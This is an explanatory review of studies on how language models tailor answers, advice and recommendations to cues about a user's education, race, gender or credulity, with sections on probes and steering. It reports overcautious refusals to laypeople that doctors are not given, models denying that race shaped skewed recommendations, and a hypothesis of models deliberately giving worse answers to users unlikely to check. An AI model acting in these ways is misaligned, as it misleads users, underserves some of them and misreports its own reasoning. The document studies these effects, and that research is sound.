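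Kearney and colleagues found that answers to factual questions can depend on earlier conversation that has no bearing on them, and that these changes differ between groups of users. They measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so the study does not show which group got the worse answers. It also does not show that the models inferred anyone's gender or age. Some PRISM users stated these outright, and many of the conversations were about the user's values or a controversial subject, which could change the answers by itself. The researchers controlled for the type of conversation but not for its content.

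### Later tests and newer models

An early attempt to reproduce sandbagging failed. In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues added "very educated" and "very uneducated" user biographies to 750 reasoning problems that they had checked by hand, and tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3. Both kinds of biography lowered average accuracy by about one point, and accuracy was 0.1 points higher for the uneducated users. The result suggests that poorly educated users don't get worse answers to every kind of question. It doesn't contradict the lower accuracy on questions about popular misconceptions, because most of these problems tested common sense, arithmetic or logic.

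In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a one-line description of the user before factual questions and told the models to answer objectively. They varied the user's authority, reading level and credulity. Authority had no consistent effect: Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better for low-authority users on trivia and for high-authority users on expert-level science. Credulity had a much larger effect. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 87.6% of the trivia questions correctly without a description, 78.3% for a sceptical user and 49.4% for a credulous one. It tended to lecture credulous users about critical thinking.

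The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost no accuracy on trivia, but on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions, its accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% for credulous users and 16.0% for sceptical ones. Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, lost three to four points on biomedical questions when the user description was unrelated to the subject, compared with 22 points for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Evidence on 2026 models mostly concerns what answers leave out. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models for help with quitting smoking and counted how many of seven basic facts, such as nicotine replacement and withdrawal symptoms, each answer mentioned. Five of the six models gave fewer facts to users who claimed medical expertise than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices 4.17 facts on average and experts 2.74. GPT-5.5 was the exception,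 with 4.72 for novices and 4.92 for experts. The models may have assumed that an expert such as a pharmacist already knows the basics. A program counted the facts by matching phrases, so it could have missed some that the models put in technical terms. The expert and novice users also differed in job and smoking history.

All six models named prescription medicines less often to teenagers. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to middle-aged and retired users. Part of this difference is justified, because US regulators have not approved these medicines for teenagers who want to quit. But Yousefi and colleagues note that the official US guidance for this age group calls the evidence insufficient and does not advise against treatment.

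*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) isolated a single trait more cleanly. Cahyono gave five models 100 everyday questions, each with a short list of remembered facts about the user, and changed only one part of the list. In one version, the added lines described the user as anxious about detailed health or money information and "not good with numbers", but did not ask for shorter answers. Compared with irrelevant lines, these raised the share of answers that left out critical information by 7 to 12 percentage points for three models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to Haiku 4.5. For GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, the increase could have been chance.

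Cahyono also tested a case closer to inference, in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers during an unrelated chat and the model wrote its own notes for later. All five models usually recorded the remark, and GPT-6 Luna turned it into general advice to use "gentle, reassuring language". With these notes, four models left out critical information more often than with neutral notes. But only DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly did so more often than with notes from the same chat without the remark, so for the others much of the effect may have come from having an earlier chat at all.

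### What could explain the gaps

One possible cause is distraction, since language models can lose accuracy when a prompt contains irrelevant text, whoever the text describes. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that the factual accuracy of three personalised systems fell steadily as more of the user's history went into the prompt. If distraction is the cause, a biography of an educated user should do about as much harm as one of an uneducated user, which roughly fits Llama 3's results on SciQ. Distraction also fits Akpinar and colleagues' analysis of 2,000 questions on which an unrelated description changed whether the answer was right. The models often claimed to lack the knowledge, or remarked that the question did not suit the user. But distraction does not explain why Claude scored 25 points lower on SciQ for an uneducated Iranian than for an educated one with the same hobbies.

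Models might also imitate how people answer such users in the training text. *AI Deception* (2023) suggests that a question in textbook prose tends to get a textbook-quality answer, while a question full of errors tends to get a poorer one. If so, the wording of the message should matter more than any stated fact about the user, and the effect should exist before developers train a model on human ratings. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested the effect of wording on 34 open models, using about 191,000 variants of real writing requests. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests but not their misspellings, and the least fluent requests got much worse replies.

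Wording affects factual accuracy too. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on a broad knowledge test in standard English, and between 68.8% and 73.7% on versions in the English of Arabic, French, German or Japanese speakers. The drop may come from rewording that made the questions harder to understand, rather than from imitation. In the biography experiments, GPT-4 did worse on TruthfulQA for users like Jimmy and Alexei, but the difference disappeared when the language of the biographies matched, which fits a wording effect better than an education effect. The difference remained for Claude, so wording alone cannot explain it.

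A third explanation is that developers train chat models to produce answers that people rate highly, and someone who believes a myth may prefer an answer that confirms it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people, and a program trained to predict their preferences, sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with a misconception to a truthful correction. This would produce a gap by education only if less educated raters preferred such answers more often and their messages contained cues to their education. The experiment tested neither condition.

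If rater preferences cause these errors, the errors should occur mainly on questions with a popular wrong answer. This holds for GPT-4 and Llama 3, whose drops in accuracy for less educated users were statistically significant on the 437 TruthfulQA questions written to exploit models' weaknesses, but not on the other 380. Claude's accuracy dropped about equally on both kinds of question, and it dropped most on SciQ, whose exam questions were not designed around popular myths.

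*Caution* toward users whom a model takes to be vulnerable would instead lead it to refuse, leave out details or refer them to a professional, especially on sensitive subjects, while giving other users the same information. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, compared answers to a patient and to a doctor who described the same clinical case. A model would give the doctor a schedule for coming off a drug but refuse to give it to the patient. Where safety rules conflicted with what the patient needed, answers to laypeople contained the recommended actions 13.1 points less often. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that a refusal alone could result from a lack of knowledge, from safety training that makes the model withhold the information, or from a separate filter that removes it. When the model gives the doctor the information, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it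 refuses the patient.

This kind of caution is widespread in 2026. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental-health cases. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of replies to clinicians. Clinicians need that advice less, so the difference is partly sensible.

Refusals explain only part of Claude's lower accuracy for some users. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tables, Claude's accuracy fell by about 11 points on average across five biographies of foreign users with little schooling. Its refusal rate rose by about 7 points, so refusals may explain roughly two-thirds of the loss. For Americans with little schooling, Claude refused no more often than in the control, but its accuracy still fell by three to four points on both question sets, which must be due to wrong answers.

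The remaining explanation, *deliberate adaptation to who can check the answer*, would matter most for evaluators. If it is correct, a model gives wrong answers to questions it could have got right, and gives them to people who will not notice. The drop for credulous users in the trivia test fits this, but other results don't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much accuracy for sceptical users on the harder questions, and Claude 3 Sonnet did worse on trivia for a sceptical conspiracy theorist (42.0%) than for a credulous user. Many of the bad answers were open refusals or lectures, which would do little to mislead a credulous user. Experts also got fewer facts about smoking, although they are the people most likely to notice a gap.

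These results are evidence against adaptation as a general explanation, but they do not rule it out for a particular model, and training on user feedback can teach a model to single out certain users. Education is also a poor proxy for the ability to check answers. For example, Sharon Williams, the neuroscientist, may know no more about the colour of Greek statues than Jimmy does. A direct test would keep the biography the same and change only whether the user has the answer key.

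## Advice and recommendations that change with the user's apparent identity

Most requests for advice have no single right answer, so it is harder than with exam questions to tell when a model has served one user worse than another. Two people who ask where to live may need different answers, and a difference is only suspicious if they asked for the same thing. Researchers therefore write requests that are identical apart from one cue about the user and compare the answers.

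### Places to live and study

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent seven chat models about 120,000 requests for recommendations. In each one, an invented high-school student asked for five American universities, or an invented graduate with a new job asked for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. The users also gave details such as test scores or a budget, which the researchers varied in the same way for every racial group.

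Some users stated their race ("Keep in mind that I am Black"). Others mentioned a sport, job, hobby or place that the models had listed as stereotypical of one group. A third set wrote part of the request in a dialect, such as "I be in school" instead of "I am in school". The researchers then used official statistics to find what share of each recommended place's students or residents were of the user's race. The table gives the average percentage for Black users of four of the models.

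| Model | Recommendation | No cue | Dialect | Associations | Race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Universities | 9.4 | 9.5 | 14.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Universities | 7.3 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Universities | 9.1 | 8.8 | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Universities | 8.7 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | Neighbourhoods | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Neighbourhoods | 9.4 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
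| Llama 3.1 405B | Neighbourhoods | 8.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Neighbourhoods | 11.3 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |

Stating one's race raised the share roughly two to four times. This is arguably good service, since a user who writes "keep in mind" is asking the model to use the information. Some models used it crudely, though. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to Black users were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over half for Gemini's. White users got much the same places whatever they disclosed. GPT-4o's neighbourhoods were 39.2% white on average whether users gave no cue or said they were white, so the default answer was already close to the one for white users.

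The associations are the harder case, because these users never asked the model to consider race. Associations raised the Black share of the recommended neighbourhoods by about 6 to 20 points in six of the models. (The published neighbourhood figures for the seventh, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeat its university figures, apparently by mistake.) But some neighbourhood requests included a sentence beginning "I really want to live near" that named an amenity, so a model could have suggested an area because it had what the user asked for, without guessing anything about race. The university requests are a better test of stereotyping because they mentioned only sports, clubs and after-school jobs. The rise in those requests was never more than 5 points, and GPT-4o mini showed none.

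After each recommendation, the user asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When race had only been implied, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. But the recommendations were skewed even when the models answered no. In those cases, the neighbourhoods Gemini recommended to Black users were 17.8% Black, compared with 11.3% for users who gave no cue. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models obscure the influence of race. Some of the denials may have been accurate, though, because the list would be skewed even if an amenity, rather than race, had determined it.

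Dialect alone barely changed the recommendations, but it had a much stronger effect in an earlier experiment that asked models what the writer was like. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers gave the models short texts, such as tweets, in African American English or standard American English. Some texts were paired by meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and a version beginning "I am so happy". The researchers then compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives describing the writer after texts in each dialect. They took the adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, of Americans' stereotypes about racial groups.

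The five adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The stereotypes triggered by the dialect were closest to those Americans reported in 1933, and on average were even less favourable. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death. Single features such as "finna" or "ain't" had an effect on their own, and the effect was stronger in texts with more of them. The researchers found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard English could not adequately explain the results.

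The two experiments are compatible. Hofmann and colleagues gave the models only the text and asked them to judge its writer, while a model recommending a neighbourhood could use a budget and a commute. They also measured probabilities, which can shift without changing the final answer. Finally, their models judged a third party rather than the user, so their experiment is more relevant to a model that screens job applicants than to one that advises its own user.

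### What ChatGPT stores about a user

ChatGPT can carry facts about a user from one chat to the next. Its Memory feature saves details that come up in conversation, and users can describe themselves in custom instructions. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested how a user's name affects a chatbot's answers. They took 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early 2024, using only the first message of each chat. Six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, answered them as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. GPT-4o then compared two answers to each request without being told which group had received which, and judged whether giving the first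 answer to one group and the second to the other would be a harmful stereotype.

Chance alone produces some stereotyped pairs. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model picks each reading half the time, whoever asks. In 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs, the woman gets education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, it is the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first:

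net rate = stereotyped pairs − reversed pairs = 25% − 25% = 0

On a random sample of requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly between names. The correlation between the ratings and those of human judges was 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for Hispanic compared with white names, so the results on race are less certain.

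These low rates are for ChatGPT as a product, which adds safeguards to the model. The message containing the custom instructions also included instructions to treat the user's profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests and not to mention it unless a request directly concerned it. Names stored through Memory produced harmful stereotypes about twice as often as names in the custom instructions. For four of the models, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, the training stage in which developers reward a model for preferred answers.

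A first name is also a weak cue. The researchers note that changing only the name can't reveal differences that come from how people write or what they write about.

Opinions are a stronger cue than names. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up new ChatGPT accounts, then running on GPT-4o, for two invented Americans. One prioritised gun rights, thought abortion should be illegal, opposed diversity programmes and worried about vaccination. The other held the opposite views, and neither named a party. The researchers either entered the opinions as custom instructions or discussed them until ChatGPT saved them to memory. ChatGPT kept arguing against the conservative account's views on diversity programmes and vaccination, so the researchers eventually told it directly to remember them. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared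 the answers with those from an account with no stored opinions.

The two accounts got similar answers about the effects of climate change, and their opinions had no visible effect on which news stories ChatGPT picked. The answers on how to improve the world differed a lot. With the conservative opinions as custom instructions, ChatGPT recommended securing borders and supporting church programmes. With the liberal ones, it recommended education for girls and marginalised communities, and putting pressure on governments over climate targets. None of the four opinions concerned immigration, so the model had added a conservative view that often accompanies the ones it was given. It may have assumed something like "this user votes Republican", or it may simply have extended the pattern in the opinions.

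The researchers also measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Conservative answers based on stored memories and conservative answers based on custom instructions overlapped by 0.23 on average. Conservative and liberal answers overlapped by 0.24 under either method. By this crude measure, changing how ChatGPT had learned the opinions altered the wording about as much as reversing the opinions did. However, the researchers asked most questions only once per account, so their data don't show how much two answers to the same account would have differed by chance.

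### Guesses and advice in newer models

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, one author informally tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, with few trials of each kind. The models readily stereotyped characters in fiction, giving one called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both.

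The author then built two users over several messages. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, the other double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about what salary to expect, and afterwards the author asked the model to estimate each user's current income. Gemini estimated about $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second, but its salary advice was $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second, a difference of under 2%. Claude's estimates also differed much more than its advice. GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure but pointed out the same cues.

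It is unclear what these estimates measure. $85,000 is a high income for someone who can't heat an apartment, so Gemini may have based its guess partly on the job in the salary question. It may also have formed the guess only when asked. The small difference in advice makes sense either way, because pay varies by job.

Book and travel recommendations, by contrast, varied with the user's writing style. A user who asked for a book in a chatty message with a smiling emoji and two exclamation marks was more likely to get romances, while a plain request more often brought science fiction and thrillers. For travel, the models stressed safety and wellness to users who wrote in a feminine style and adventure and nightlife to those who wrote in a masculine one. The author suggests that training has taught the models to let guesses about the user influence some answers, such as book recommendations,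 but not others, such as salary advice.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and the small versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, whether an employer or landlord was breaking the law, or what starting salary to request, and the models could reply only with yes, no or a number. In a separate step, the researchers asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2's guesses had no detectable connection with its medical or legal advice, but its recommended salaries differed by $1,239 between guessed races. That difference is small for most professional jobs but still unjustified, because the prompts specified the job, city, education and experience.

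Neither this study nor the other large one from 2026, described below, covered books or holidays, so only the informal test supports that half of the claim. The author's explanation also fits the university and neighbourhood recommendations poorly. Choosing where to live is a serious decision, yet race strongly affected the neighbourhoods that the models of early 2025 recommended. Newer models may do better, but budget and neighbourhood questions are too different for results on one to predict results on the other.

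### Different cues for the same group

Most of these experiments represent a group by a single cue, such as a name, and treat the result as the model's behaviour toward that group. Tonneau and colleagues tested this assumption with four kinds of cue for the same groups: a stored note giving the user's first name, a stored note stating the user's race and gender, an earlier conversation by a real person from the group placed before the question, and a question written in African American English.

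For each question, they calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

They then correlated the shifts across thousands of questions. A correlation of 1 means that two cues shift the answers to the same questions in the same direction. Cues of the same type had nearly the same effect for Black and white users, with a correlation of about 0.98, while different types of cue for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66. For example, a note with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name changed the answers almost identically, so most of the change came from something other than race, perhaps the mere presence of a note.

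Some of this pattern could come from the way the researchers calculated it. They measured every shift on a question by subtracting the same answer, the one given without a cue. GPT-5.2 gave that answer only once per question, so a chance "yes" moves all the shifts together and inflates every correlation. Dialect had the weakest correlation with the other cues, about 0.49, but there was only one dialect version of each question, while the figures for names average over dozens of names. The dialect figures are therefore noisier, which lowers their correlations. Noise of this kind can't explain the results for earlier conversations, which also average over many users but still correlated at only about 0.7 with the other cues.

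Which group had higher values also depended on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues compared Black and white users in nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least one cue showed higher values for Black users while another showed lower ones, and the error margins did not overlap. The same happened in eight of nine combinations for gender. In 32.4% of cases, a single cue gave a different direction for the racial difference than the majority of cues did.

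In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six cues on seven models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini, and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. These correlations don't necessarily contradict the results above, because they compare the answers themselves, not how each cue shifts them. Models recommend a doctor's visit more readily for crushing chest pain than for a hangnail, whoever asks, and such differences between questions produce a high correlation even if two cues push the answers in opposite directions. This is clearest for salaries, where correlations exceed 0.98 because the recommended pay varies far more between jobs than between users.

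The differences Weeber and colleagues found between groups also depended on which cue indicated the user's identity. They examined 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 combinations when the user stated the attribute in the message, in nine when the cue was real earlier conversations, and in one when it was a name in the system prompt. The researchers consider earlier conversations the most realistic cue, but another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine combinations. On one task, the models judged who was in the wrong in a dispute described on Reddit. Earlier conversations often led to higher accuracy for Black users and lower accuracy for white users, while stating the user's race had the opposite effect.

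Nearly all this evidence comes from short, fixed-format answers. Weeber and colleagues found few differences in their one open-ended task, writing about political issues, but that task had only 166 requests.

### Did the model infer the attribute?

Taken literally, the claim that a model gave a woman different advice because it had inferred that she was a woman means that the cue affected the answer only by changing the model's estimate of her gender. We can test this with the correlations.

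Take race, and to keep things simple suppose that every user is either Black or white. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to the user being Black. For question *i*, let *Bᵢ* be its answer to someone it is sure is Black and *Wᵢ* its answer to someone it is sure is white. If the cue matters only through *p*, then:

answer = *p* × *Bᵢ* + (1 − *p*) × *Wᵢ*

shift = (*p* with the cue − *p* without it) × (*Bᵢ* − *Wᵢ*)

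The first factor depends only on the cue and the second only on the question. Two cues for Black users should therefore shift the answers in the same pattern, with a correlation of 1. If one cue is much weaker, as a name is compared with a direct statement, all its shifts should be smaller by the same proportion. A cue for a white user lowers *p*, so it should shift every answer the opposite way, giving a correlation of −1 with the shifts from a cue for a Black user. If the model already treats every user as white, the cue should have no effect. Tonneau and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.66 between cues for Black users, instead of 1, and about 0.98 between cues for Black and white users, instead of −1 or no effect.

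The formula is a simplification, and the shared baseline inflates the measured correlations, but the comparisons between groups lead to the same conclusion without relying on the formula or the correlations. If race mattered only through *p*, the difference between Black and white users would have the same sign for every cue that raised *p* for Black users but not for white users. In most combinations, the sign depended on the cue, so the cues must also have affected the answers other than through the model's estimate of race.

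The text itself is one such route. Tonneau and colleagues scored each prompt's reading difficulty from the length of its sentences and words. This score helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, while the model's own guess about race helped in seven. They also cite a concurrent study in which the topic of the earlier conversation was an important predictor of the advice.

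OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's, with shifts ranging from −8% to +8% depending on the task. Tonneau and colleagues take this as evidence that a cue can change answers without any measurable inference about the user. OLMo may still have guessed the user's race without stating it, as Gemma did in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments. But a hidden guess can't be the whole explanation, because it would have to produce the same pattern of shifts whatever the cue.

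The emoji in the book request raises the same problem on a smaller scale. When the author asked afterwards who had written the chatty message, the models said it was probably a woman, and sometimes pointed to the emoji. This doesn't show that they recommended romances because of the assumed gender. The emoji could have led to the guess and the romances separately, because people who write playfully, men included, may tend to like light reading. One test would be to keep the emoji and have the user mention that he is a man. If the models then recommended thrillers, the assumption about gender would have mattered. Another would be to send the plain request under a woman's name. If the models still recommended science fiction, that would suggest that the emoji had acted directly, or that the name was too weak a cue. When the author tried names on other questions, a request signed by a woman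 got the same advice as one signed by a man, while a user who stated that she was a woman got advice tailored to women.

For fairness, it may matter little whether a model infers a user's gender or only responds to something correlated with it. If women use more emojis than men, a model that recommends more romances in response to emojis will recommend more of them to women on average. But that difference is weak evidence that the model has inferred anything about the person who wrote the message.

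## Probes trained to read a user's attributes from activations

When a change in a model's answers is weak evidence that it has inferred something about its user, researchers can look for the inference in its activations. Asking the model to explain its answers is not a good substitute, because language models often give convincing but false explanations. In 2024 a group at Harvard University trained probes to read four user attributes from the activations of Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion weights that Meta released in 2023.

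### Building a probe

Conversations with users of known attributes are scarce, so the Harvard group had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write some in which a made-up user had a given attribute. The group labeled each conversation with the attribute it had requested. The attributes covered four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status.

The group then ran Llama 2 Chat on each conversation and recorded the activations after an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". To predict the next word, the model has to use whatever information it has about the user's gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues later reused this kind of prompt and the group's steering method. Each layer of this model computes 5,120 numbers per token, which we can call *x*.

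For each subcategory, such as "female" or "older adult", they fitted a list of 5,120 weights, θ. The probe's output is:

*p* = σ(θ · *x*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The product θ · *x* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to bring *p* close to 1 for conversations with that kind of user and close to 0 for the others. Age has four such probes, and the prediction is the age group whose probe gives the highest *p*. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier could learn to work out the attribute itself, so its success would show little about the model.

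These *reading probes* correctly identified age in 98% of conversations, gender in 94%, education in 96% and socioeconomic status in 97%. Always guessing the most common group would have been correct in 25%, 50%, 33% and 33% of conversations, respectively.

But the added sentence might itself cause the model to guess an attribute, such as gender, that it had not already inferred. The group therefore trained a second set of probes, the *control probes*, on the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. These were slightly less accurate, at 96% for age, 91% for gender, 93% for education and 95% for socioeconomic status. So a weighted sum of the activations can pick out these attributes even without the added sentence.

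### Steering with the probe's weights

The weights also show which way to push the activations. To steer the model towards "female", the researchers multiply the weights of the "female" probe by a number *N* and add them to the activations in several layers:

new *x* = *x* + *N* × θ

Suppose a layer computes only two numbers per token, *x* = (1, 2), and the probe's weights are θ = (0.5, −1). The weighted sum is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the probe gives a probability of 0.18 that the user is a woman. Steering with *N* = 2 adds 2θ to the activations, which become (2, 0). The sum is then 1 and the probability is 0.73. The probability always rises because steering adds the probe's own weights, so the rise doesn't show that steering works. The test is whether the model's answers change.

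The Harvard group tested this with 30 questions for each attribute, and on most of them the steered answers fitted the chosen attribute. For example, the model gave different advice on the same question about flights to Hawaii depending on whether the researchers had steered it towards a low or a high socioeconomic status.

A dashboard called TalkTuner shows the four probe readings next to the chat and lets the user change them. In a study with 19 participants, people liked seeing the readings, felt more in control, and found that the readings helped them notice biased answers. This is evidence that such a display is useful, but weaker evidence that it shows the information the model would have used without intervention, since a participant who changes a setting and gets a different answer has only repeated the steering experiment.

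### Several models and real writers

The original study covered one model and made-up users. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several open models in a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* They split the claim into two parts, that cues in the text change the model's representation of the user and that this representation changes the model's answers.

For the first link, the researchers deleted single words from the user's message and measured how much the probe's prediction changed. They also tested their probes, trained only on made-up conversations, on Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender, and the probes were right 89.5% of the time. The data originally included non-binary users, but the researchers dropped them because of problems in the conversations and the resulting classifiers, such as confusing non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

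For the second link, the researchers edited the user representation while the models answered 120 requests. The edits had the same effect as stating the attribute in the prompt. As the researchers gradually pushed the representation towards higher socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items. Damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since random damage probably wouldn't raise prices in proportion to the edit.

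Chen and colleagues conclude that this "User Model" causally influences the answers, though they call the analysis delicate because it has to separate subtle cues from confounding variables. Confounding is hard to avoid with role-played users because the language model writing their messages uses its own associations with the group, as in Staab and colleagues' simulated chats. The probe therefore learns from both stereotypes and self-descriptions.

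### When the topics contradict what the user said

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 templated conversations to separate stated attributes from stereotypical topics. Some users stated an attribute in their greeting, while others gave no personal detail, as in the miso soup conversations. The topics were either stereotypical of one group or neutral, such as bread or watching movies. The researchers trained their probes only on the greetings, such as "Hello, I'm a 16-year-old" or "Hello, can I ask you some questions?", and added a "no information" category for greetings that revealed nothing.

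The probes reached 100% accuracy on the greetings in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, as expected, because each greeting contains the answer. The main test is what the same probes predict several rounds later.

A second measure needed no training. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word, so a more probable word has lower surprisal. The researchers checked which group's name had the lowest surprisal as a continuation of the unfinished sentence about the user.

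The probe and surprisal measures sometimes disagreed, so a probe's failure to detect an attribute is poor evidence that the model hasn't inferred it. When users stated their gender and then talked about neutral topics for six rounds, OLMo's probe still identified that gender in only 44.1% of cases, but the word for it still had the lowest surprisal in 90.4%. OLMo apparently kept the information in a form that the probe, which was trained on greetings, could no longer detect. When users gave no gender but talked about stereotypically female topics, OLMo's probe never chose "female", yet the word had the lowest surprisal in 74.4% of these conversations, compared with 16.4% of the neutral ones.

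Probes can also assign attributes without evidence. In neutral conversations where the user had revealed nothing, the probe on Gemma classified 60.6% of users as male and 35.6% as female, although "no information" was an option and the correct answer. It also classified every one of these users as a child. The effect of stereotyped topics is therefore best measured as the change from this baseline. Stereotypically female topics raised "female" from 35.6% to 92.6%, and stereotypically male topics raised "male" from 60.6% to 71.9%.

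In the conversations where the two kinds of cue conflicted, the user stated one identity and then brought up topics associated with another. The table shows the results for Gemma after six rounds, in per cent. The last two columns give the share of answers that named only that group when the user asked questions such as "What are some books or movies that represent people from my background?" or "What pronouns would you use to address me?"

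| User's stated identity | Topics associated with | Probe: stated group | Probe: topics' group | Answers: stated group | Answers: topics' group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Women | 55.8 | 41.4 | 46.4 | 8.6 |
| Woman | Men | 69.0 | 29.4 | 41.4 | 7.8 |
| Non-binary | Men | 27.4 | 56.4 | 26.7 | 23.4 |
| White | Asian people | 32.0 | 68.0 | 33.7 | 1.8 |
| Black | Hispanic people | 23.9 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 1.8 |
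| Asian | White people | 98.6 | 1.4 | 61.8 | 0.0 |

After six rounds of conversation on stereotyped topics, the probe often predicted the identity associated with the topics instead of the one the user had stated. Topics associated with white people had little effect. Llama's probe matched stated identities more often. It still predicted "Black" in 99.2% of cases when a Black user discussed topics associated with Hispanic people, but it predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gender was the only attribute for which stereotypes could override the user's own statement in all three models.

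After Hispanic-coded topics, the probe on Gemma classified Black users as Hispanic in 74.2% of cases, but only 1.8% of Gemma's answers named Hispanic people alone, and 46.2% still named Black people. The main effect was that Gemma often left out the race it had been told. When Black users asked "What is my race?", it answered correctly 71.6% of the time after neutral topics and 18.0% after Hispanic-coded ones.

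This gap has two possible explanations, and both may be true. The probe may overstate what Gemma had concluded about the user, or the researchers may have missed part of the effect because they counted only answers that named a group. Their method would miss an answer that recommended a Lunar New Year festival to an Asian user without mentioning race. The gender results show that at least some of the change reached the user, since the group associated with the topics appeared in 7.8% to 26.3% of answers.

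### Correcting the model through the probe

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probe's weights to push the models back towards the identity that the user had stated. After this, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. All three models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers, including OLMo, which had tended to forget it.

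As they increased *N*, the strength of the push, Gemma mentioned the user's group more and more in its stories, until the output was little but the group's name. At moderate strength, then, the direction makes the model treat the user as a member of the group, and at high strength it makes the model output the group's name. One would expect this from a probe trained at the end of "I think the gender of this user is", where the model is about to name a group.

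Steering a model towards "no information", the category for users who had not stated anything, mostly failed, and the answers named the stereotyped group more often than before. One likely reason is that the probe had learned this category from greetings such as "Hi" and "How are you doing?". Its direction may represent something like the start of a conversation, and adding that to the activations would not remove an assumption that was already there. Removing an inference seems harder than replacing it with another.

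### What the wording alone predicts

The high accuracies in the Harvard study looked like strong evidence for a user model. In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg, an independent researcher, tested how much of that accuracy required a language model. Garg trained a simple classifier on the Harvard group's published conversations, using counts of words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations or to any language data beyond these conversations.

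Garg calls the classifier's accuracy the *floor*, because a probe must score above it to show that the model adds anything to the wording. The table compares this floor with the accuracy of the published probes. The last column shows a harder test, in which the classifier learned only from conversations written by GPT-3.5 and then classified ones written by Llama 2 Chat.

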